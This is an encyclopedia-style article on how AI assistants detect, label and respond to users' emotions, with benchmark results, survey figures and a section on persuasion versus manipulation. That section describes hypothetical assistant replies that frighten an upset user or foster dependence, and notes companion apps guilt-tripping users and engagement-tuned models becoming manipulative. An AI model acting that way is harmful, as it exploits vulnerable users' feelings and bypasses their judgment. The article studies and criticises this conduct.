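# Emotional processing in AI assistants: detecting, naming and acting on users' feelings, and the risks of manipulation and dependence

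## How an assistant can process a user's feelings

Emotional processing in an AI assistant means inferring what a user feels from their words, voice or face, and adapting the reply to it. It is part of affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with machines that recognise, interpret or simulate human feeling. An assistant can infer feelings without having any itself. If it detects distress, it can answer more helpfully than if it took every message literally, but it can also use that information to keep the person talking for longer than is good for them. How it uses the information depends a good deal on what its makers want from the conversation.

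ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, could respond to a user's feelings in a crude way. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published it in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by searching each line for keywords and turning the user's words back as a question or remark. If a user claimed to be "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", the script could reply with an expression of sympathy that repeated the word. People confided in it anyway. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He became a lasting critic of handing such conversations to machines. Rosalind Picard, an engineer also at MIT, was more hopeful. She named the field with a 1995 paper and a 1997 book, both titled *Affective Computing*, and argued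 that computers need some skill with emotion to deal naturally with people. In one of her examples, a kitchen robot greets its owner cheerfully, registers a mumbled answer, smoke and a slammed pot, then lowers its voice and stops chatting. She also wrote with Jonathan Klein about the danger of such technology being misused to manipulate people.

### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is the broad word for feeling and covers both emotions and moods. An emotion is fairly short and is about something, as when a person is angry at someone or afraid of something. It comes with changes in the body, face and voice, and in what the person is inclined to do. A mood lasts longer, often for hours or days, and need not be about anything in particular. A low mood that has lasted a month calls for a different answer than anger at one decision, which may be gone by morning, but a single message rarely shows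 which of the two the user is feeling.

A user might write to an assistant, "I'm fine. They promoted Sam instead of me again. Help me write my resignation letter tonight." Most human readers would doubt that the user is fine. Psychologists have three common ways of describing feelings, and each would give a different account of what the user feels.

Categories are the simplest way to represent a feeling. In 1972 the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: anger, fear, disgust, surprise, happiness and sadness. He had argued from fieldwork in Papua New Guinea that facial expressions of emotion are universal. Under this scheme the message might count as anger, sadness, or both if the scheme allows more than one answer. A category is easy to store and act on, but it doesn't record degree, so mild annoyance and fury both count as anger.

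Scales record the degree of a feeling. The usual two are valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. If each goes from −1 to +1, a reader might place the message at (−0.7, +0.5), unpleasant and fairly agitated. These scores can show a trend. A user whose valence falls from −0.2 to −0.7 over ten messages is feeling worse, even if categories would have recorded "sad" ten times. Anger and fear get similar scores because both are unpleasant and agitated, but angry and frightened people usually want different help. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance (how far the person feels in control), partly to distinguish anger from fear.

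Appraisal explains an emotion by how a person judges an event against their own goals, including whether it matters, whether it helps or hinders, who caused it, and whether anything can be done. The sender of the message wanted the promotion and did not get it. If the sender blames the managers, anger is likely. Shame is more likely if they blame their own work, and sadness if they blame nobody. The word "again" suggests a pattern that the sender may no longer expect to change, in which case resigning would be a way to take back some control. Of the three descriptions, an appraisal is the most useful for writing a reply because it includes a guess at what has gone wrong. It is also the hardest to get right, because it depends on facts about the sender's goals and workplace that the three-sentence message does not contain.

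### Four steps from message to reply

Whatever description it uses, an assistant that responds to feelings has to get through four steps, which together make up the emotional-processing pipeline.

1. Detect. The system looks for evidence of feeling. Here the evidence conflicts: "I'm fine" points one way, and "again", "tonight" and the resignation point the other. The result might be a set of probabilities, say 0.5 for anger, 0.3 for sadness and 0.2 for no particular emotion. Errors are common at this step.
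2. Name. The system settles on an emotion label, the word or number by which it records the feeling. Taking the highest probability gives "angry". A stricter rule that demands at least 0.6 before recording any emotion would give no label at all, from the same evidence.
3. Route. The label can decide which model, script or person handles the message. Nothing in this one suggests danger to life, so most designs would leave it with the ordinary model, though a cautious one might pick a model that the developers tuned for sensitive conversations.
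4. Choose a goal. The assistant settles what its reply is meant to achieve. It could write the letter and say no more. It could write the letter and suggest sleeping on it, or ask what happened before writing anything.

The last step, goal formation, is the easiest to overlook because the user never sees the alternatives. All three replies are polite and fit the label "angry", but they reflect different views of what the sender needs and how far an assistant should second-guess a plain request from an adult.

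An engineer can build the steps as separate modules. A classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into classes) returns the scores, one rule turns the scores into a label, a second rule picks the route, and a goal module sends an instruction such as "be supportive and ask one question" to the model that writes the reply. The route and the goal depend on the message only through the label. If a user writes "I'm fine" in a message that otherwise makes clear they aren't, and the message is labelled "neutral", the routing and goal modules work from "neutral" too. Errors also accumulate. If each of the four modules is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right together only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

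A single large language model can go from message to reply without any such stages. It produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the whole conversation so far. The words "again" and "tonight" affect those probabilities directly, which makes the model much better able to discount "I'm fine". However, it may hold no emotion label for anyone to check, and no line of code states the goal. Developers can shape its behaviour through training and written instructions. They can also ask it what the user feels, but its answer may not reflect what shaped the original reply. In a system with modules, an auditor can read the log, find the wrong label and fix the rule, but the log also creates a privacy risk because it records people's feelings.

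The two designs are easy to combine. A language model can write every reply while a separate classifier checks the conversation for signs of self-harm and intervenes only when its score passes a threshold. The model then handles most feelings implicitly, and the system explicitly labels only the few that the developers consider dangerous.

### General-purpose assistants and companion apps

Two kinds of chatbot process users' feelings. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are sold for many tasks. They run on what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a paper by researchers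 at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon universities, distinguishes companions, which developers design for emotionally responsive conversation and sometimes an intimate role, from earlier systems, which they designed for tasks. Both kinds of chatbot may use much the same technology, since developers often adapt general models to narrower uses.

*She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Some used Replika, a companion app, as a writing assistant and ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, as an emotional confidant. They liked similar things in both, such as replies that felt personal and endless patience.

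Estimates of how many people confide in chatbots depend heavily on the question asked. The most careful figures for the United States come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots. One adult in ten, or more than 25 million people, used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Young adults were more likely to use them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which breaks the same survey down by age.

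Other surveys give higher numbers, mostly because they include more kinds of use or different groups of people. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI in one study had turned to it for some kind of help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center that shares its title with the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon paper, counts 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that a third of the more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in a 16-country Gallup survey had used AI as a companion.

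| Source | Population | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US chatbot users | Emotional support or advice | 20% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US chatbot users | Companionship | 8% |
| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | Nearly a third |
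| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses, including entertainment | 27% |
| Gault | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |

The 27% is less alarming than it looks because two-thirds of that group had used AI to entertain themselves, and only a fifth had used it when they felt lonely. That fifth is about 5% of adult internet users, close to the 4% that Gottfried and colleagues found for companionship. This reasoning doesn't lower the Gallup figure, but that survey's respondents are much younger, and "companion" may mean different things to a teenager in Brazil and one in Japan.

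Most emotional use in the United States probably happens on general-purpose assistants. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI. A tenth of adults get emotional support from chatbots, so Character.AI users would make up less than a third of that group even if all of them sought comfort there. Gottfried and colleagues did not ask about Replika or smaller companion apps, so the share for companion apps could be larger. The Elon survey also suggests that general-purpose assistants dominate, since 83% of its companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, though it did not establish which chatbot they had used for which purpose. Companion apps matter more than their number of users suggests because their business depends on attachment, and some of their users develop emotional dependence, a persistent need for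 the chatbot that harms the rest of their lives.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do by giving them something to weigh, such as a fact or a consequence they had overlooked. Emotional manipulation uses a person's feelings to steer a choice in a way that bypasses or overrides their judgment. Both can involve feelings, so the mention of an emotion is not enough to tell them apart.

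Suppose an assistant's goal is to slow the resignation down. It could draft the letter and add that a resignation is hard to take back, that the sender sounds angry, and that the letter will be just as good tomorrow. The sender can consider all of that and still send the letter. Or the assistant could hint, with no evidence, that people who quit in these circumstances seldom find work again. That might well stop the letter, which might even be best for the sender, but it would still be manipulation because it would work by frightening someone who is already upset. A third reply might tell the sender that nobody in that office ever valued them and that the assistant always will. This would serve the company that runs the assistant. Some companion apps similarly try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

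One check for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the person were told honestly how it works. This is more useful than looking for lies or secrecy, because a true remark can manipulate if it comes when it will hurt most ("Sam is younger than you, isn't he?"), and a guilt trip can succeed on a person who sees what is going on. An assistant's calm tone passes the check, since few people would mind learning that it writes calmly because they are upset, but the remark about Sam fails. The check misses some guilt trips, and other cases are hard to judge, such as a warm manner that makes people readier to accept advice of any quality.

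A system that reads feelings can use the same information to help users or to manipulate them. If the assistant has inferred that the sender feels humiliated, it can avoid opening with praise for Sam. It could also use that inference to choose a remark that would hurt, and use an estimate of arousal to choose the hour when the sender is least likely to think twice. Detection, naming and routing can be identical whether the goal is helpful or harmful. Bengio and colleagues place "influence and manipulation" among the risks from malicious use, which fits a fraudster with a chatbot, but a company that trains its model to prolong conversations could also make it manipulative without anyone intending to.

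Surveys give only a rough idea of how often chatbots manipulate people. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 22% of American adults who use language models said they had felt manipulated. The true share could be lower, because some of them may have been thinking of flattery or a sales pitch, or higher, because some people may not have noticed that a chatbot manipulated them.

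## Detecting feelings from text, voice and face

Evidence of a user's feelings can come from their words, voice, face or bodily signals. Published accuracy figures range from below 20% to above 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the material researchers chose and in how they decided which answers were correct.

### What counts as a correct answer

To score a detector, researchers need to know the true feeling, which they call the ground truth. They can ask the person what they feel, ask observers what the person seems to feel, or tell an actor which emotion to portray and treat that emotion as the correct answer.

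The message from the passed-over employee who wrote "I'm fine" and asked for a resignation letter could get three different labels. The sender might tick "humiliated" in a private questionnaire, strangers who read the message might mostly say "angry", and a researcher who hired an actor to read it in a flat voice would record "neutral". A system that returns "angry" matches only the strangers' label. Asking the sender can also give a wrong answer, since "I'm fine" is itself a self-report and probably a false one.

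Observers often disagree with speakers about what the speakers feel. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' ratings of their own feelings with observers' ratings of the same recordings, using the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and about 0 when they don't agree at all. In a collection of 273 unscripted monologues, whose speakers rated themselves straight afterwards, the coefficient was 0.30 for valence (how good or bad the speaker felt) and −0.04 for arousal (how agitated the speaker felt). Agreement was much higher, at 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal, in a collection of acted conversations whose speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings. Some of the difference is probably because watching the recordings made these speakers partly observers of themselves.

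A model trained on observers' labels inherits the gap between those labels and speakers' own ratings. One speech model scored 0.48 against observers' arousal ratings of the monologues but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, most models scored about 0.3. They did far better when people talked about things that mattered to them. The language model gpt-oss-20B scored 0.8 for valence on the most personally significant monologues and close to zero on the least significant. This is encouraging for assistants, because people usually confide about things that matter to them. However, gpt-oss-20B also judged which monologues were significant, so it may have chosen the ones whose emotions were easy for it to detect.

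Acted expressions are the most convenient ground truth for researchers, but also the furthest from ordinary life. In *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that research on posed faces has confused how accurately people read someone's feelings with how they respond to the look of an expression, regardless of the feeling behind it. A detector that does well on actors can recognise performed emotion, but this may or may not help with a user who is trying to hide something.

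### Text

For text, the input is the message and, in better systems, the conversation before it. The simplest method looks up each word in a lexicon, a list of words that people have rated for valence, arousal and dominance, and averages the ratings. This method is likely to misread the employee's message, because "fine" counts as pleasant and "promoted" probably does too, although Sam got the promotion. A language model can better discount "fine" because it uses the surrounding words. Its output may be a single label, a set of probabilities or a sentence of description.

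In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) tested both methods on the same transcripts. One set, MELD, contains lines from the television series *Friends*, each labeled with one of seven emotions. Picking the emotion closest to the average word scores was right for 19% of the lines, not much better than the 14% expected from guessing. GPT-audio, an OpenAI model, got 60% from the same words. On eNTERFACE'05, a set of sentences written to express one of six emotions, the lexicon got 73% and GPT-audio 82%. The language model's advantage was largest where the words don't state the feeling outright, as in the resignation message. Actors performed both sets, so these scores don't measure how well either method detects what a speaker privately feels.

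Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, came closer to that. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked which of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral") their own posts expressed. Paid readers and five language models then predicted the writers' labels. The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of predicted labels that the writer had chosen) with recall (the share of the writer's labels that were predicted).

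The models averaged 0.40. Human readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28. The models and the similar readers had the same precision, 0.38, but the models had higher recall, 0.50 against 0.29, meaning they identified more of what the authors felt. The models tested were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better. But the low human scores suggest that accuracy is partly limited by the posts themselves, because authors leave out much of what they feel. A friend of the author might also have scored higher than both the models and these readers.

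### Voice

A voice system starts from the sound wave. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) lists pitch, speech rate and intensity (roughly, loudness), features that linguists call prosody, as closely tied to emotion. Older systems measured these features over short slices of sound and passed the numbers to a classifier. Most current systems use a neural network that first learns general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled speech, then trains on recordings labelled by emotion. If the employee said "I'm fine" aloud, a slow, quiet delivery might raise the probability the system assigns to sadness, and a loud, clipped one the probability of anger.

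A simpler design transcribes the speech and analyses only the text. This discards the tone of voice, and the transcript can contain errors. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) notes that automatic transcription performs poorly on emotional speech and usually makes more errors on words with extreme prosody. Transcripts are therefore likely to be less reliable when the speaker is very upset.

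Audio language models take in sound directly, but they are not yet good at judging emotion from it. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial and open systems on 280 English clips with seven labels. Each speaker performed the same script in three different emotions, so that the words alone would not give the answer. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest at 44.3% and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 lowest at 27.9%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

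The systems' most common mistake was to label emotional clips as neutral. They answered "neutral" 45% of the time, though only one clip in seven was neutral, and they recognised just 15% of the fearful clips. This kind of error is easy to overlook because the assistant carries on as normal with someone who is frightened. The benchmark has weaknesses, since only one reviewer checked each clip and there is no human score for comparison. It comes from the company Besimple AI, but anyone can download the clips and repeat the test.

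### Tone or transcript?

Several research groups have tested whether audio models use tone of voice at all or rely mostly on the words. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used recordings of actors saying bland sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", with various emotions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right emotion from eight options for 35% of the recordings. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, no model scored above 23%, though always giving the most common answer would have scored 33%.

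*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models judge a speaker's emotion by words or by tone. The researchers had speech synthesisers read 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, then told four models to judge by tone and ignore the meaning. When a sentence named an emotion, as in "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", the models' answers matched the voice only 25% to 29% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They matched the words 80% to 100% of the time. A classifier using only the sound got about 50%. Human listeners scored between 39% and 62%, depending on the synthesiser, and 71% on real recordings. The voices therefore conveyed emotion, though imperfectly, and the models mostly failed to use it. A similar model might well judge the employee's "I'm fine"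 by its words, even when spoken in a breaking voice.

*Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) reports that mainstream methods, not just these four models, lose accuracy when tone and words disagree. *DEAF* (2026) builds on the synthetic recordings and adds tests of whether models notice background sounds and a speaker's age or gender, which a transcript does not reliably reveal.

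Information about tone does usually get into the model. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) examined the internal activity of four open audio models on pairs of utterances with nearly the same words but a different tone. In eight of 11 combinations of model and test, the model's late layers contained the right answer, but in seven, the final answer made less use of the sound than of a written note describing the tone. Artificially strengthening the internal signal for one tone shifted the answers towards it. This intervention was crude because it had that effect whether or not the answer was correct, but the result suggests that better training could fix much of the problem without a new way of encoding sound.

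### Faces and signals from the body

A camera system finds the face in each frame and measures how it moves. One common scheme, the Facial Action Coding System, numbers the visible movements as "action units". Unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* explains that researchers have treated both as cues for happiness. A classifier then converts the pattern of movements into an emotion label. Some neural networks skip the action units and label the image directly.

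Measuring facial movements is easier than inferring feelings from them. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) dispute that inference. For a scowl to reveal anger, people would have to scowl most of the time when angry (reliability) and rarely when they felt anything else (specificity). Both would have to hold across cultures and situations, and researchers would need good independent evidence that the people they studied were angry. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the link is too weak for anyone to confidently infer an emotion from a face.

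Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl on about 25% of the occasions when they are angry. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Suppose someone is angry in 100 moments out of 1,000 and scowls in 25 of those 100. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 900, that adds 45 scowls. A detector that labels every scowl "angry" would be wrong about 45 of the 70 scowls and would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments. Better cameras would not help, because the detector in this example already detects every scowl.

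Evidence from professional actors supports Barrett. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with at least moderate reliability and specificity. *More than just smiling* found no specific facial pattern for five positive emotions, including awe and admiration. The paper's explanation is that some of these feelings may show in other ways, such as tears, which leaves room for better detection.

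The psychologists Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy think Barrett applies the wrong standard. In a companion article that the Association for Psychological Science summarised, they replied that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even without a one-to-one match to six basic emotions. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) later tested this idea in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, using 45,231 recordings of people watching short, emotive videos and reporting what they felt. When averaged over many viewers, facial movements predicted the average reported feeling well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The movements carried information about at least 12 kinds of feeling.

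Predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate. One American viewer's expression captured 14.5% of the variance in the average American expression, and one Japanese viewer's captured 3.1%. The researchers had also asked participants to use their faces expressively, which few people do while typing to a chatbot. Cowen and some of his co-authors worked at Hume AI, whose voice-emotion system came second in the *VocalAffectBench* test with 38%. Their data support using faces to gauge how an audience reacts to a film, but are closer to Barrett's view when an assistant has to read a single user.

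Watches and wristbands can also measure heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweat. These signals mostly track arousal. They do not reliably distinguish fear from excitement, and climbing stairs also changes them, so a watch might show that the employee's heart was racing while they typed, but not the reason.

### Adding context and combining channels

A more ambitious reply to Barrett is that no sensible system would rely on the face alone, just as people don't. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett describes a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams that viewers interpret differently once they learn she has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. The study of professional actors found that, across many emotions, observers judged a face differently when they also read the scenario. These findings show that context strongly affects how people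 judge a face, but not that it always brings them closer to what the person feels.

*OneEmo* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more thorough recent attempts to build such a system. It started with a small open model of about 4.5 billion parameters that takes in video and text. A larger model wrote out reasoning that led from the clues in each clip to its known label. An automatic check flagged reasoning that did not support the label, and psychology postgraduates repaired it. The small model was trained on these examples and then by trial and error, with rewards for the right answer, the right format and sound reasoning. For some tasks, the reasoning score depended on whether claims about the video matched facts that a separate model had extracted.

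The training raised the average score across four tests of basic emotion recognition from 44% to 69%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72% and GPT-5-mini scored 55%. The results include no human score.

This success is weak evidence against Barrett's view. The researchers instructed the larger model to generate the reasoning for basic emotions by following Ekman's theory and working from visible expressions, which builds in the assumption that Barrett disputes. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that datasets of this kind often rely on scripted film. A high score on such material shows that a model can label actors' performances much as the people who made the dataset did.

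Adding a channel can even reduce accuracy. When Jing and Laban gave GPT-audio the recording as well as the transcript, its accuracy with the more detailed of their two prompts rose from 81% to 91% on the scripted sentences but fell from 61% to 54% on *Friends*. They also estimated how likely it was that the words and voice of each utterance conflicted. When the model had the audio, its odds of an error rose by 15% to 25% across three datasets for each standard deviation increase in that estimate. GPT-audio clearly uses the voice, unlike the models that relied almost entirely on the words, but it has trouble determining which to rely on when the two conflict. Its 91% on the scripted sentences is also less impressive than it looks, because it scored 81% from the words alone.

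| Source | Material | Classes | System and input | Score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Social media posts, authors' own labels | 28 | Five language models, screenshots of posts | F1 0.40 | F1 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Debaupte and colleagues | Acted speech, neutral scripts | 7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, audio | 44% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Acted speech, neutral sentences | 8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | 35% | – |
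| Corrêa and colleagues | Synthetic speech, tone often at odds with words | 4 | Four audio models, audio | 21% to 41% | 39% to 62% |
| Jing and Laban | *Friends* | 7 | GPT-audio, transcript | 60% to 61% | – |
| Jing and Laban | *Friends* | 7 | GPT-audio, transcript and audio | 54% to 58% | – |
| Huang and colleagues | *Friends* | 7 | OneEmo, video and text | 55% | – |
| Huang and colleagues | *Friends* | 7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, multimodal | 63% | – |

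The four *Friends* results come from two papers with different scoring rules, so they can be compared only roughly. Still, the best multimodal score is just a few points above GPT-audio's score from the script. Jing and Laban suggest that emotion in this dialogue often depends on earlier lines, which are missing when a model is given one line at a time. If they are right, the reply to Barrett is stronger on context than on extra channels. Assistants are well placed to benefit, since they usually have the whole conversation. They can also ask the user, which none of these benchmarks allowed.

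### Differences between groups of users

A detector can be accurate on average and still be much worse for some people. Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements went with similar experiences in Japan and the Western countries but differed in intensity. A system that learned from American faces could therefore misjudge how strongly a Japanese user feels, even if it identified the feeling correctly. The evidence on Japan comes from only 61 participants, each of whom watched many videos.

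*Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* reports that listeners can identify emotions in foreign speech at better than chance, though perception differs between languages. Corrêa and colleagues cite earlier research in which language also affected whether listeners relied on the voice or the words. A fixed rule such as "trust the tone" could therefore work for speakers of one language but mislead the system about speakers of another. *VocalAffectBench* cannot reveal such errors because all its speakers have General American accents.

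With written posts, readers who resembled the author did slightly better (0.32 versus 0.28). Li and colleagues tried to give language models the same advantage by stating the author's demographic details in the prompt. The improvement was statistically significant but marginal, which makes it a weak reason to collect such details from users.

The effects of age and disability are harder to assess from these benchmarks. The public files of *VocalAffectBench*, for instance, omit demographic data, so outsiders cannot check whether the systems do worse with older speakers. There are good reasons to expect errors. Wrinkles can look like part of a frown, Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face and flatten the voice, and facial paralysis can remove half of a smile. A detector trained on people without these conditions might label such users sad or neutral whatever they felt, and the voice systems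 in *VocalAffectBench* already label speech "neutral" far too often. For these users, a typed message may be better evidence than a face or voice.

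## Naming the feeling

Once a system has detected signs of a feeling, it has to record them in a form its other parts can use. If the later steps receive only this record, a system with no label for shame can't route ashamed users differently from sad ones.

### Four ways to record a feeling

An emotion label can be a single word, a set of probabilities, a point on one or more scales, or a sentence. The table shows what each kind of label might look like for the message from the employee who lost a promotion to Sam and wants to resign tonight.

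| Format | Possible record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | "angry" | Any sadness, the strength of the anger, and the system's doubt |
| Probabilities | anger 0.5, sadness 0.3, no emotion 0.2 | The strength of the anger, and whether the sender feels two things at once |
| Valence and arousal | (−0.7, +0.5) | The difference between anger and fear, and the cause |
| Free text | "Says they are fine, but seems hurt at losing another promotion" | A fixed value that a simple rule can check |

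Probabilities express uncertainty that a single word leaves out, but they are ambiguous. Scores of 0.5 for anger and 0.3 for sadness could mean that the sender feels one or the other, or both. If the scores must add up to 1, new evidence of sadness also lowers the score for anger, even though people are often angry and sad together. A system can avoid this by scoring each emotion separately, say 0.8 for anger and 0.6 for sadness.

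Scales suit a system that follows a user over time, but averages can mislead. Someone who alternates between hope (+0.7) and despair (−0.7) has an average valence of 0, the same as someone who feels little. Language models also handle some scales better than others. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four fairly small models' ratings of English sentences with people's. The correlations were 0.49 to 0.67 for valence but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal, so an arousal score from one of these models is weak evidence that a user is agitated.

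Free text can record the most detail about a feeling, including causes and contradictions, and it works well if another language model will read it. Ordinary software can't easily count these descriptions or compare them with a threshold. A fluent description may also contain guesses that look like facts. For example, "humiliated in front of the whole team" would be plausible for the employee, but the message doesn't mention a team.

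### Why readers choose different labels

Developers often train and test text systems on labels from paid readers. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents one of the largest such sets, 58,000 English Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions or "neutral". Three to five people read each comment. Inoshita and colleagues calculated that all the readers chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments. Readers agreed in part on 80.0%, and no two readers shared a label on 6.3%.

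Some of this may reflect who the readers were. All of them were native English speakers from India, which Hugging Face's *GoEmotions* page, a copy of the dataset's documentation, lists among the likely biases. They may have missed slang or sarcasm that an American reader would have recognised.

Readers also have different labeling habits. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) compared 76 of the *GoEmotions* readers with others who had judged the same comments. Most used about as many labels as everyone else, but one chose almost two extra labels per comment. Readers also differed in which emotions they treated as separate. For example, some tended to mark anger and annoyance together while others kept them apart, and the number of labels they used overall did not fully explain this difference. Two people could therefore understand a comment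 the same way and still label it differently.

Researchers usually combine readers' labels by majority vote, which hides most of the differences between them. Suppose three people read the resignation message. One marks both anger and sadness, one marks only anger, and one sees no emotion. In a second group of three, two mark anger and one marks sadness. The majority label is "anger" in both groups, with two-thirds of readers marking anger and one-third marking sadness. Only the first group includes someone who thought the sender felt both. Öhman and colleagues use a similar example to argue that researchers should keep each reader's answers. They also want datasets to distinguish "no emotion" from a blank or an explicit "unclear", which *GoEmotions* readers chose in 3,411 of 211,225 judgments.

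Vote shares are still an improvement on a single winning label. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) proposes using them as "soft labels", so that developers train and score models on the spread of human opinion. General language models reproduce that spread poorly without such training. Inoshita and colleagues had the four models label each of 2,000 *GoEmotions* comments 40 times and treated the answers as votes. The models' answers varied only slightly more on comments people disagreed about, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24. An older, smaller model trained on *GoEmotions* reached 0.47.

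A general model's consistency in labelling is therefore not good evidence that people would agree with its labels. The models came closest to human readers on gratitude and love, which people tend to express in obvious words, and did worst on approval and realisation. The resignation message is probably one of the harder cases, since the only feeling it states is "fine".

### Labelling messages to a crisis line

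A longer list of labels can record finer differences between feelings, but it also gives a model more wrong labels to choose from. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,478 conversations about grief between Black texters and volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service. Social work researchers read 100 of the conversations and identified 37 labels, including longing, numbness and worthlessness, which a list of six basic emotions would have missed. The messages were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the team used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model they could run themselves.

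The system assigned each message exactly one label, using up to three stages:

1. The model receives the definitions of the labels, the message and up to five earlier ones. It writes a label and a one-sentence reason, and the system accepts the answer if it contains a valid label in the right place.
2. If that fails, the system ignores the written answer and compares the scores that the model gives to the first token of each possible label. The highest score wins.
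3. If the top two scores are very close, the model answers five more times with some randomness, and the most common label wins.

The team tested the model on 493 messages that people had labelled. It chose the same label 36.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a random baseline. Accuracy rose to 66.7% when the team merged the labels into seven basic emotions, and to 84.2% when it merged them into positive, negative and neutral. Many errors were therefore near misses, such as "hopeless" instead of "worthlessness". The random baseline scored 58.2% on the same three classes, which makes the 84.2% less impressive.

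In this test, the model saw each message alone. In their main analysis, Gong and colleagues also gave it the earlier messages because this made the labels steadier, although it slightly lowered accuracy. The label changed from one message to the next about 64% of the time, down from 84%. Steadier labels are more plausible for a conversation about grief, but a model can also repeat the same wrong label.

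One texter, writing in African American Language, described feeling alone and hiding it from their children, and said only a son understood. The model labelled the message "hopeful" and gave the son's understanding as its reason. If an assistant's later steps received only that label, they would have no sign of the loneliness. Even a perfect model would lose information here, because the system allows only one label per message and grieving people can feel hope and distress together.

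### Passing the label on

Programs often have to pass emotion labels to one another. *Emotion Markup Language (EmotionML) 1.0* (Baggia, Pelachaud and colleagues, 2014) sets out the World Wide Web Consortium's common format for doing this. EmotionML can describe a feeling by category, scale, appraisal or "action tendency", which is what the person is inclined to do, such as approach or avoid. It also records the strength of a feeling separately from the system's confidence. For example, `<category name="anger" value="0.8" confidence="0.5"/>` records strong anger with a confidence of only 0.5. A single probability of 0.5 would leave out how strong the anger was.

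An EmotionML record can also include the time, the channel that revealed the feeling (such as voice or text), what triggered it and whom it is aimed at. For the employee, the trigger could be Sam's promotion and the target the managers. These fields can hold much of the information needed for an appraisal, but an earlier step has to work out what to put in them.

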